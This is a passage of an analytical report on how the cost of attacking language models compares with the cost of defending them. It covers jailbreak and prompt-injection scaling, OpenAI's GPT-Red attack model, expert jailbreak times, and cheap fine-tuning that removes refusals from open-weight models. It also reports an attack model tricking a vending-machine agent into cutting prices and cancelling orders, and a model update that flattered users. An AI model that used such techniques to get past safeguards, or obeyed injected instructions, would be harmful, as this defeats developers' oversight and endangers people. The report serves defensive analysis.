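The smallest models went through 60 rounds and the largest through five, which kept the total computing roughly similar. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing, because each round used more.

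For each saved copy of a model, Howe and colleagues estimated how much computing per example the attack needed to flip 2 per cent of the answers. They plotted this against the computing already used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. The slope of each line, which is the scaling slope, was below 1 at every model size they studied. But the lines for larger models lay higher and further to the left, so for the same amount of computing used on defence, the attacker needed more.

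An attacker who spends just enough to reach the 2 per cent line succeeds on an average of one example in 50, so a breach costs about 50 times the plotted figure. This changes the cost ratio but not the slope.

### What each doubling buys

A straight line on such a chart corresponds to the formula

*A* = *kD*<sup>s</sup>

where *A* is the attacker's required spending, *D* the defender's spending, *s* the slope and *k* a constant that depends on the model and the method of defence. Doubling *D* multiplies *A* by 2<sup>s</sup>. The slopes in this table are illustrative.

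| Slope | Attacker's required spending when *D* doubles | Cost ratio *D*/*A* | Rise in *D* that doubles *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | rises 41% | 4 times |
| 1 | 2 times as much | unchanged | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | falls 29% | 1.59 times |

If both budgets double at a slope of 0.5, the attacker has twice as much money but needs only 1.41 times as much to maintain a 2 per cent success rate, so the rate rises. After ten doublings, the developer is spending 1,024 times as much and the attacker needs only 32 times as much. At a slope of 1.5, the attacker would need almost 33,000 times as much after ten doublings.

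Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, had described the early results more favourably. In a talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), he told developers that they could double an attacker's costs by doubling their own, which is a slope of 1. The paper reported the slopes below 1 the following year.

Gleave also warned that defence cost orders of magnitude more than attack, and added that leading developers have far more computing power than he does. Whether an attacker can afford an attack depends on how the ratio of defence cost to attack cost compares with the ratio of the developer's budget to the attacker's. An attacker with a thousandth of the developer's budget can't afford an attack while the cost ratio is below 1,000. If the slope is below 1, the cost ratio keeps rising as the developer spends more, so an attacker whose budget grows as fast as the developer's will eventually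 be able to afford an attack.

### New attacks and reusable ones

One result for spam shows how much depends on whether an attacker can reuse an attack. Before adversarial training, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute on each example succeeded half the time. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) After adversarial training that used 0.001 per cent of the pretraining compute, ten times what the attack used on one example, the same attack succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time.

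An attacker who can try one message after another used two millionths of the model's pretraining compute per breach before adversarial training, and at least ten millionths after it. The developer's adversarial training also used ten millionths in total. For a Pythia model with 11.6 billion parameters, that is about 35 minutes on a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second, or $1.74 at $3 an hour.

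Howe and colleagues built a new attack for every example. At that rate, a thousand breaches would cost the attacker at least 1,000 times what the developer spent on defence. At a slope of 0.5, every fourfold rise in defence spending halves that ratio, so the two sides' costs would be equal only if the developer spent a million times as much, which is ten times the cost of pretraining.

The conclusion reverses if one attack works everywhere. The attacker then pays for it once, and over 1,000 uses each breach costs a thousandth of what the developer spends. A reusable attack is probably harder to find than a single-use one, but for 1,000 breaches it is cheaper as long as it costs less than 1,000 times as much. A universal jailbreak is a reusable attack, so the experiment provides little evidence about the case that worries developers most.

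It also covers the cost of only one method. If the same shares held for a model that cost $1 billion to pretrain, one attempt would cost $1,000 and a breach at least $10,000. By contrast, FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at $58 each. Attackers will use whichever method is cheapest, and its slope may be quite different.

### Larger models

The most hopeful finding for defenders is that the lines move with model size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured this effect by reanalysing the published data for eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and registered the method before looking at the results. The amount of adversarial training needed to hold the gradient attack to 10 per cent success on spam grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.78.

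Doubling the size of a model therefore raised the compute needed to defend it by about half. As a share of pretraining compute, this fell from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest. The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, although the interval for word length was too wide to support a conclusion.

The attack ran for the same number of steps against every model, and the cost of each step rises in proportion to the model's size. If the attacker's spending grows in proportion to size and the defender's grows as size to the power 0.60, then *A* grows as *D* to the power 1/0.60, which gives a slope across model sizes of about 1.7 (1.3 to 2.4 over Canale's interval). The slope is therefore below 1 for a developer who keeps hardening the same model, and above 1 for one who moves to larger models and hardens each to the same standard.

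That calculation leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model. Every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute grew in proportion to model size, and counting it as part of the defence lowers the slope to 1. If developers increase the text in proportion to the parameters, as is common, pretraining compute grows with the square of model size and the slope is 0.5. Leaving pretraining out is reasonable, since developers build larger models to sell them. But Gleave points out that a more capable model is also worth more to an attacker who breaks it.

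The exponent of 0.60 may be too low. Smaller models went through more rounds against attacks that strengthened more slowly, and Canale suspects that this inflated their costs. For the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the estimate was 0.25, but its interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether 0.60 is too low. The training method also matters more than any exponent. None of the models reached the 10 per cent target at any cost measured when trained against random text instead of the gradient attack.

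### From spam filters to assistants

If Canale's line held for a trillion-parameter model pretrained on the same amount of text, defence would cost roughly 0.003 per cent as much as pretraining. That model would be almost 400 times larger than any in the data. Some evidence suggests that the cost rises faster at larger sizes, but it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Canale makes no claim about today's leading assistants.

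The classifiers resemble the safeguard filter in a real defence, which also sorts text into two groups and can be fairly small. But outsiders can't normally get the weights of a commercial filter, so they can't run the gradient attack on it directly. The assistant behind the filter is harder to compare with the classifiers, because it writes answers and someone has to judge whether they are harmful. On the refusal task, larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted better, but their developer had already given them safety training, and the researchers didn't measure a slope for them.

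Unfamiliar attacks are a more serious problem. Training against the gradient attack also protected models of every size against a weaker attack that doesn't use gradients, but it worked less well when the attacker could put text in a different place. The training attacks always added text at the end of a message. When the attacker added it nine tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or not at all. When the text came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Howe and colleagues found that slopes were even worse for the defender against attacks not used in training, which an attacker is free to choose.

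However, the defence was about the simplest available. Howe and colleagues think that cheaper ways of generating training attacks could change the slopes, and they didn't measure slopes for filters, account checks or combinations of layers. They briefly tried one simple filter, which looks for improbable strings of text, and concluded that it wasn't a practical defence on its own. A better method can also raise *k*, so that each dollar spent on defence buys more protection, as Chen and colleagues' new training comparison did for prompt injection.

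### Longer reasoning as a defence

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and OpenAI researchers proposed letting it work for longer as another way to spend on defence. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra computing makes two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for the tasks, so the defence didn't depend on predicting the attack.

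In one test the model had to solve a sum and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any given strength the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

Unlike those tasks, requests for harmful help often lack clear rules. On these requests, an automated attacker kept succeeding within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this partly to the grading, because the attacker often rewrote the request until answering it no longer broke OpenAI's policy. Longer reasoning did help against a set of 35 known jailbreaks.

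More reasoning also helped against human attackers. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between were almost the same, at 15.6 to 16.8, and each average is based on only 20 successful attacks.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on 12 open models, with reasoning lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 per cent of planted instructions with the shortest reasoning and 75 per cent with the longest. Refusals of plainly harmful requests hardly changed.

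Wu and colleagues also found a danger in showing users the model's reasoning. One model's reasoning was free of the attacker's planted instructions about 90 per cent of the time when it was 100 tokens long, but less than 20 per cent of the time at 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning has more chances to include something harmful. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, 100 tokens would do so about 1 per cent of the time and 16,000 tokens about 80 per cent of the time. They caution that harmful text in the reasoning does not always cause real harm, and many companies hide the reasoning. Hiding it helps less if the model can use tools while it reasons, because the model may act on a planted instruction before it answers.

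Longer reasoning seems to protect models best when they are already hard to attack. In OpenAI's own test with altered images, the most reasoning tried cut the attack's success rate only from 46 to 39 per cent. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suggest that a model can't apply a rule to an input it misreads, and that adversarial training has to fix the misreading first. They told three image models to ignore any text in a picture and then attacked them. The instruction made the model with the most adversarial training much harder to attack, made almost no difference to one with moderate adversarial training, and failed to protect one with none. They ran each test only twice, but a separate experiment supports this finding. A reasoning model with 20 billion parameters gained little from longer reasoning until they hardened the part of it that processes images.

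### Who pays for the reasoning

A developer pays for adversarial training once per model but pays for reasoning on every request, so the cost of reasoning grows with the number of honest users. How much the developer gains from spending on reasoning depends on whether the attacker has to pay for it too.

In a prompt injection, the attacker doesn't pay for the model's reasoning. Making QwQ-32B reason 160 times as much cut the success rate of planted instructions from 65 to 25 per cent. If attempts were independent, the attacker would need 2.6 times as many for each success, which is a slope of only about 0.2 on logarithmic scales. The slope would be far steeper where the success rate falls to zero, as it did in most of OpenAI's web page tests, but the instructions planted in those tests were simple and did not adapt to the model's replies.

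A jailbreaker who pays by the token also pays for the model's reasoning. If OpenAI's highest reasoning level used ten times as much computing as its lowest, the rough doubling in testers' attempts would be a slope of 0.3. If each attempt also cost ten times as much in fees, total fees would rise about 20-fold, a slope of 1.3. An attacker with a flat-rate subscription would avoid most of that increase.

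The developer can limit its costs by saving long reasoning for suspicious or high-stakes requests, much as Anthropic sends only some traffic to its expensive second-stage classifier. Attackers then have a reason to make the model think less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and it worked well on o1-mini but less well on o1-preview. Monitoring can detect unusually short reasoning. Unusually long reasoning can also be a warning sign, because at most settings attacks succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases where the model reasoned longest.

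## Whether attack and defence chase each other without end

A scaling slope describes a contest in which both sides keep using the same methods. Real attackers look for new methods when a developer blocks the old ones, and the developer must respond again. If both sides keep spending and neither gains a lasting advantage, the contest is a Red Queen dynamic.

The term comes from evolutionary biology. In 1973, Leigh Van Valen tried to explain why, in the fossil record, a group's chance of dying out seemed not to depend on how long it had already survived. He proposed that a species' adaptations only keep it level with its competitors, because they adapt too. He named the hypothesis after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she has to keep running to stay where she is.

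In a Red Queen dynamic, years of patches to an AI assistant would not make the next break any harder. The measure to watch is the cost of developing a new attack against the current model with the best methods of the day. In this dynamic, that cost stays about the same from release to release, although both sides keep spending. It rises until attackers give up if the developer is winning, and falls until the safeguards hardly matter if the attackers are.

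A one-off patch stops a known attack but may not change the cost of developing a new one. A developer who only reruns old attacks on each new model will therefore see progress even if new attacks keep succeeding.

### The argument for an endless chase

The argument has three premises:

1. Attackers see the defence before they move.
2. A patch blocks the attack that the developer found and little else.
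3. Rebuilding an attack costs less than rebuilding a defence.

If all three hold, every patch leads to another attack at a price attackers can afford.

A developer has to release a safeguard before attackers decide how to get past it, but outsiders see little of a closed system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), government testers received information that real attackers would not have, including the exact wording of the company's policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. After release, the developer also sees the attackers' traffic, and it can ban accounts and change a filter without retraining the assistant. Four private testing organisations began work on GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026. By the release on 9 July, OpenAI had dealt with everything they reported.

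OpenAI argues that attackers face a further difficulty in cybersecurity, where serious misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, OpenAI expects that the attacker's costs would rise exponentially. This holds only if a failure sends the attacker back to the start. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of getting through each of 50 exchanges would then complete the whole series about once in 194 tries. If they could retry only the exchange that failed, they would need about 56 exchanges in total. Bans push attackers towards the first case because a banned attacker may lose the work already done. A universal jailbreak avoids the problem, which is why OpenAI concentrates on blocking those.

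The evidence on how much a patch covers is mixed. Before the GPT-5.6 release, OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and the best one it found had a 10 per cent success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks despite the safeguards. Further work on the safeguards cut that jailbreak's success rate to zero, but the government testers expected more searching to turn up jailbreaks similar to those they had already reported.

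Other patches have worked against a wider range of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a blog post about the company's attack model, describes a new class of prompt injection that an early version of the model discovered. These attacks succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen and colleagues trained their model against written injections, which also protected it against injections hidden in pictures.

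The premise about cost has the strongest support. OpenAI's automated searches used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 processor, or $0.7 million to $2.1 million at the rental prices assumed earlier. The government testers often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the same model, and six hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour costs $600. Even so, a developer can spend more than attackers in every round and still make its model harder to jailbreak.

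### Two runs of a simple model

Let *x* be the number of attacks that would work, whether or not anyone has found them, as a share of the number at the start. An attacker who searches at random then pays *A*/*x* for a fresh attack, where *A* is the price at the start. In each round, the developer notices the attack in use and pays *D* to patch it. The patch also blocks some attacks that nobody has tried, so a share *s* of all working attacks survives. The next release then adds new weak points, *b*, because it has new abilities and tools. The value of *x* for the next round is

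*sx* + *b*.

In both of these invented runs, *A* is $1,000 and *D* is $100,000. In the first run, 95 per cent of attacks survive each patch and each release adds 5 per cent of the original number. In the second, 70 per cent survive and each release adds 3 per cent.

| Patches so far | Price of a fresh attack, first run | Price of a fresh attack, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,370 |
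| 5 | $1,000 | $3,980 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $7,970 |
| 20 | $1,000 | $9,930 |

The first run is a stalemate. After 20 rounds the developer has spent $2 million and the attacker about $20,000, and the next attack still costs $1,000. The developer's money isn't wasted, though, because without patches the first attack would have kept working at no further cost to the attacker.

In the second run, the developer eventually makes new attacks unprofitable. Suppose an attack earns $5,000 before the developer patches it. The attacker continues after the sixth patch, when a new attack costs about $4,860, but gives up after the seventh, when it costs about $5,740. By then the developer has spent $700,000 and the attacker about $19,000.

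The developer pays 100 times the attacker's starting price in both runs, so that gap can't explain why they end differently. It affects how long each side can afford to continue. Who gains ground depends on how much each patch blocks and how much each release adds. In the long run the price settles at

*A*(1 − *s*)/*b*,

which is $1,000 for the first run and $10,000 for the second. The developer's lead therefore levels off, and keeping it takes continued patching. If the developer stopped once the price was close to $10,000, ten more releases would bring it down to about $2,500.

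Nobody has published values of *s* or *b* for a commercial assistant. Attackers also don't search at random, and their tools improve. If better tools cut the cost of searching by 10 per cent a round, ten rounds would lower that cost from $10,000 to about $3,500, even if the developer kept patching.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best public evidence on how much effort a new attack takes comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Davies works. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and over 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. They have still found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar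 model with no safeguards.

The 40-fold rise overstates how much longer it takes to develop a new attack, so it is weaker evidence of a defender's lead than it appears. The 10 minutes were spent finding and applying a publicly known attack that someone else had already developed, while the 7 hours were spent inventing a new one.

AISI doesn't name the two models, so they may also come from different developers. Davies says current models from different companies took his team from about 30 minutes to about five hours, so a change of developer alone could produce a tenfold difference. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a wider spread, of over a hundredfold. At least some developers have clearly made progress on defence that others haven't.

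AISI's newer figures are for cyberattacks:

| Model | Subject | Expert time for a universal jailbreak | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes | Used a public attack |
| Unnamed, six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours | Needed a new attack |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | Worked on every malicious request supplied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours | Testers saw how the safeguards worked |

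The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, and that AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says its cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. Some of them kept working throughout long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

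The safeguards on two successive releases were each broken within hours, despite much heavier spending on the second, which looks like a Red Queen dynamic. But AISI had privileged information about GPT-5.6's safeguards, and an outsider would have needed longer, so the result may hide a real gain in defence. The times taken to break the cyber safeguards also can't extend the biology series, because Davies's team has seen the same model take far longer to break on biology than on other subjects. AISI has not published a second edition of its report with comparable tests.

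Davies leans towards the view that attack and defence will keep chasing each other. He says that over two years his team has answered each advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks, and he expects attacks to keep getting more complex. But attacks that take more skill are also more expensive. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than the 7 hours its experts took. Developers and the best attackers could therefore reach a stalemate while all other attackers fall behind, including anyone who relies on last year's public toolkit.

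### Fixed and adaptive tests

How well a defence appears to work depends heavily on how testers attack it. In a fixed test, they choose the attacks in advance and run the same ones on every model. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes approach based on how the model responds.

Fixed tests are cheap to repeat and will show when an old patch has stopped working. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on the new model and ran new attacks with its latest attack models. Only the new attacks can show whether the developer is still ahead of attackers, because a developer can train a model until it passes any fixed test.

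OpenAI's own results show that a model can resist every attack in a fixed test and still be broken by an attacker that adapts to it. On a fixed set of known prompt injections that arrive through connected apps, GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9 per cent, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 resisted 100 per cent. But GPT-Red, an attack model that adapts to its target, reliably breaks OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5, according to its technical paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026).

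Some of an adaptive attacker's advantage comes from feedback alone. Wallace and colleagues gave an ordinary attack model a fixed number of queries to a target. It succeeded more often when it could refine its attack after each query than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the difference grew with the number of queries. A success rate from independent attempts therefore understates what a persistent attacker can do with the same number of queries.

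Adaptive and automated attacks have since beaten defences that looked strong in fixed tests. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

### Attack models on the developer's side

Developers can privately find and fix weaknesses in their assistants before attackers find them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attack model against its web-browsing assistant. The model can test a draft injection on a simulator before submitting it. OpenAI uses the successful attacks to find gaps in its defences and write specific patches.

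An attack model trained against one unchanging assistant may not work against others. Nellessen and Kachman's attacker became very good against its training target but almost useless against other models. Similarly, an assistant trained against one unchanging attacker can learn to resist that attacker's usual methods and little else. Joint training is meant to solve both problems by letting the attacker and the assistant improve together.

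GPT-Red came out of joint training of this kind. Each round has four steps:

1. Software picks a task, a harmful goal and one of several defending models.
2. The attack model tries out attacks on the defender and submits its best one.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that a real outsider couldn't carry out, and the rest go into the material that the defender reads.
4. The attack model earns a reward if it achieves the goal. The defender earns one if it resists and also finishes its original task.

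The defender can't win by refusing everything, because it has to finish the task. Using several defenders stops the attack model from specialising against one of them. Wallace and colleagues say the run used as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, and call it the largest documented training run for safety. It must have cost far more than the few hundred dollars of computing behind the academic attack models.

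Joint training can also work on a smaller scale, and in some versions a single model acts as both attacker and defender. Earlier studies reported that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, was unstable when attacker and defender trained together. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version of GRPO for joint training. A more stable method matters for cost because a run that collapses partway through has to start again.

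In a test based on a public prompt injection contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. Part of that advantage comes from being able to practise. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it could submit only one attack, and better when it could query the target first. OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the real machine cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

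OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Now 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the operator's instructions, succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker making independent attempts would need an average of 2,000 attempts to succeed once. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's ordinary ability or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

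The 0.05 per cent figure was measured just after a patch. OpenAI ran the test in settings that GPT-Red had not trained on, but the attacker was still GPT-Red, whose attacks had been used to train GPT-5.6. A Red Queen dynamic would show up only when a newer attacker faced the same model. OpenAI has seen some sign of this, since scaling the joint training further has uncovered new threats that break existing models. It has then trained models to resist those threats too, with substantial success.

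### Whether cheap attack models help the defence

An attack model makes attacks cheaper for whoever has it, including developers, who need many attacks to train against. In the invented stalemate, the developer patched once per release. Suppose an attack model lets it find and patch attacks ten times before each release, and each patch still leaves 95 per cent of the remaining attacks working. Together the ten patches leave only about 60 per cent working, and the long-run price of a fresh attack rises from $1,000 to about $8,000. The defender is then ahead, even though each patch is no more effective than before.

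Attackers can use attack models too. If theirs made searching ten times cheaper, the price of a search would fall from $8,000 to about $800, below what it was originally. Which side gains more depends on who has the better attack model and who can use it more freely.

A large developer has the advantage on both counts. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red away from outsiders, and its attack models can practise without losing accounts. Wallace and colleagues often gave GPT-Red the probabilities that the target assigned to each token, which show how close a failed attack came to working. They expect each more robust assistant to help train a stronger attacker, which can then harden the next assistant. A small developer can't pay for a run of that size, but it can reuse attacks that others have published, as Chen and colleagues did when they hardened a second model for about $220.

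The benefit also depends on how varied the attacks are, because ten patches against versions of the same attack block little more than one patch would. OpenAI found that earlier automated attackers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work.

So far the gains are clearest for prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections as the company's best model of four months earlier. When tested on jailbreaks without its outer safeguards, it did only about as well as GPT-5.5. A likely reason is that software can check whether an injected instruction changed what an assistant did, whereas somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. If that judgement is wrong, training rewards the wrong behaviour.

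That difference may be narrowing. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent in September. OpenAI credits the gain to new training techniques. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 attempts per success, up from 2 or 3. At a few cents per attempt, that is still very cheap, so most of the attacker's cost has to come from the outer filters and account bans.

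## What the costs imply for releasing model weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained refusals are the only layer of hardening that goes with the download. The argument for caution about release runs as follows:

1. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals cheaply.
2. Open models give attackers a free base for building attack models and a private test bench for attacks on closed assistants.
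3. The developer can't patch, recall or monitor a model that other people have copied.
4. Release therefore gives up most of what the developer's spending on hardening bought.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours more caution. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

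### Safeguards as shipped

Much of the evidence on open models concerns how weak their safeguards are before anyone tampers with them. Open weights have less to do with that weakness than with how easily someone can remove the safeguards.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open model. The model refused every direct harmful request, but three attacks that take little skill succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every domain, including chemical weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work, or $12.50 to $125 at $50 an hour. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged.

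The testers used DeepSeek's paid service and did not work with the weights directly. DeepSeek could have added filters to that service, so the result mostly reflects how little the company had done to harden its model.

Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, found a similar weakness in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test that ran 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse on six models. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44 per cent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and the best two stayed under 1 per cent. Each prompt was a single message, so the test doesn't measure how well the models resist a persistent attacker.

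Closed models also differ greatly from one another. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for open models much faster than for the best-defended closed models, but in about the same time as for closed models with weaker defences. According to FAR.AI's summary of Davies's talk, open models are 15 times easier to break, though Davies doesn't give that figure in the talk itself.

F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) ranks 31 models on ability and on resistance to attack. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranks fourth on ability and 24th on security. But MiniMax-M3, which is also open, ranks ninth on ability and tenth on security, and the closed Grok 4.5 has the worst security score. If a model ships with weak safeguards, that is therefore a reason to ask its developer for better hardening, whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

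### What it costs to remove them

Removing a model's safety training is the part of the argument that depends on open weights. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of selected examples. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), the computing needed fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of a much larger model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in which fine-tuning cut refusals on standard tests from 100 to 5 per cent. The table assumes $3 per GPU-hour and $100 an hour for an expert.

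| Model | Effort to remove refusals | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 minute on one processor | 5 cents |
| Llama 3 70B | 30 minutes on one processor | $1.50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Under $500 of computing and about 10 hours of expert work | Under $1,500 |

The Llama figures leave out the labour of developing the method, which is now public.

Removing refusals would matter less if it also ruined the model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested this on 21 open models, most of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They tried nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each, and kept only results in which the model's score on a general exam fell by no more than a tenth. They then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help). Under the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74, including five that researchers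 had trained to resist misuse or tampering. Without the limit on lost ability, some models scored even higher but were probably too damaged to be of practical use.

*White box attacks on the best open weight model* reports that the cheapest known methods worked much less well for removing refusals from Kimi K2.5 than for removing political bias. An attacker who met that problem could pay for fine-tuning instead.

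Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to make one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss appeared after OpenAI released the open-weight model in 2025.

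The important difference between open and closed models is how often an attacker can use a successful break, not the price of achieving it. Stripping the safeguards from Kimi K2.5 cost up to $1,500, while the seven hours that AISI's experts spent on a well-defended closed model would cost $700. If a $700 jailbreak works 400 times before the developer repairs the flaw, it costs $1.75 per breach. A stripped model keeps working indefinitely, so over 100,000 requests a $1,500 removal costs 1.5 cents per request, plus the computing to run the model.

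Closed models can share this weakness if their developers let customers fine-tune them. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fully complied with dangerous requests after being trained through the developers' fine-tuning services. A developer can screen the training data customers submit, or shut the service down.

The harm a model makes possible once its safeguards are removed depends on the knowledge it contains. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* multiplies a model's accuracy on questions related to weapons by the share of harmful requests it answers, before and after the safeguards are removed. Suppose one model gets 40 per cent of the questions right and another gets 80 per cent, and removing the safeguards raises the share of harmful requests each answers from 5 to 95 per cent. The product rises by 36 percentage points for the weaker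 model and 72 for the stronger. In the toolkit's tests on Llama models, 51 examples were enough to remove the safeguards, and the gap between the products before and after removal was wider for larger models.

### A free base and a test bench

Attackers clearly benefit from having free models to start from. Ntais built an attack model on open weights, as did Nellessen and Kachman, and Franco broke Anthropic's models with uncensored open models that needed no further training. When the target is also open, attackers can practice on it privately and for free, as Nellessen and Kachman did.

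The value of the test bench depends on transfer, and attacks often lose most of their force when they move to another model.

| Attack | Success on the practice model | Success on another model |
|---|---|---|
| Ntais's attack model | 81.0% (GPT-OSS-20B) | 33.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Nellessen and Kachman's attack model | 67.0% (Qwen2.5-32B) | At most 1% (three commercial and open models) |
| Gradient attack tested by Ehghaghi and colleagues | 52% or 99% | 15% (Qwen3-8B) |

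The last row has two figures because the paper's text and results table list different practice models. A rate of 33 per cent would still be useful to an attacker, who would need about three attempts per success. But none of these targets had all the filters and account checks that protect the best-defended assistants, and an attacker can't practise against those defences on an open model.

Attacks seem to transfer better between related models. For example, the DeepSeek jailbreak worked unchanged on the next model. If a company sells a closed assistant and publishes an open model with similar safety training, attackers could therefore use the open model to develop attacks on the closed one. OpenAI published such a model when it released gpt-oss, which it trained with its latest safety methods and data. Otherwise, releasing one more open model helps attackers little, because they already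 have many to test attacks on.

### What hosts can still control

The claim that nobody can recall a published model is the strongest part of the argument. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. According to F5 Labs, Anthropic likewise suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, retrained the safety classifier and restored access on 1 July, and the reported attack technique is now blocked in over 99 per cent of cases. DeepSeek can make repairs like these to its own service but not to the copies of its models that other people hold.

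Running an open model still takes hardware, and the largest models are too big for an ordinary computer. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. An H200 processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes about ten of them. At the $4 an hour assumed earlier for each H200, that costs about $40 an hour.

Many people send their requests to an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) notes that the provider is often the laboratory that made the model. A provider can filter requests, keep records, close accounts and stop offering a model, but it doesn't always do so. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) found a filter on Moonshot's own Kimi K3 service but none at the one outside host it tested.

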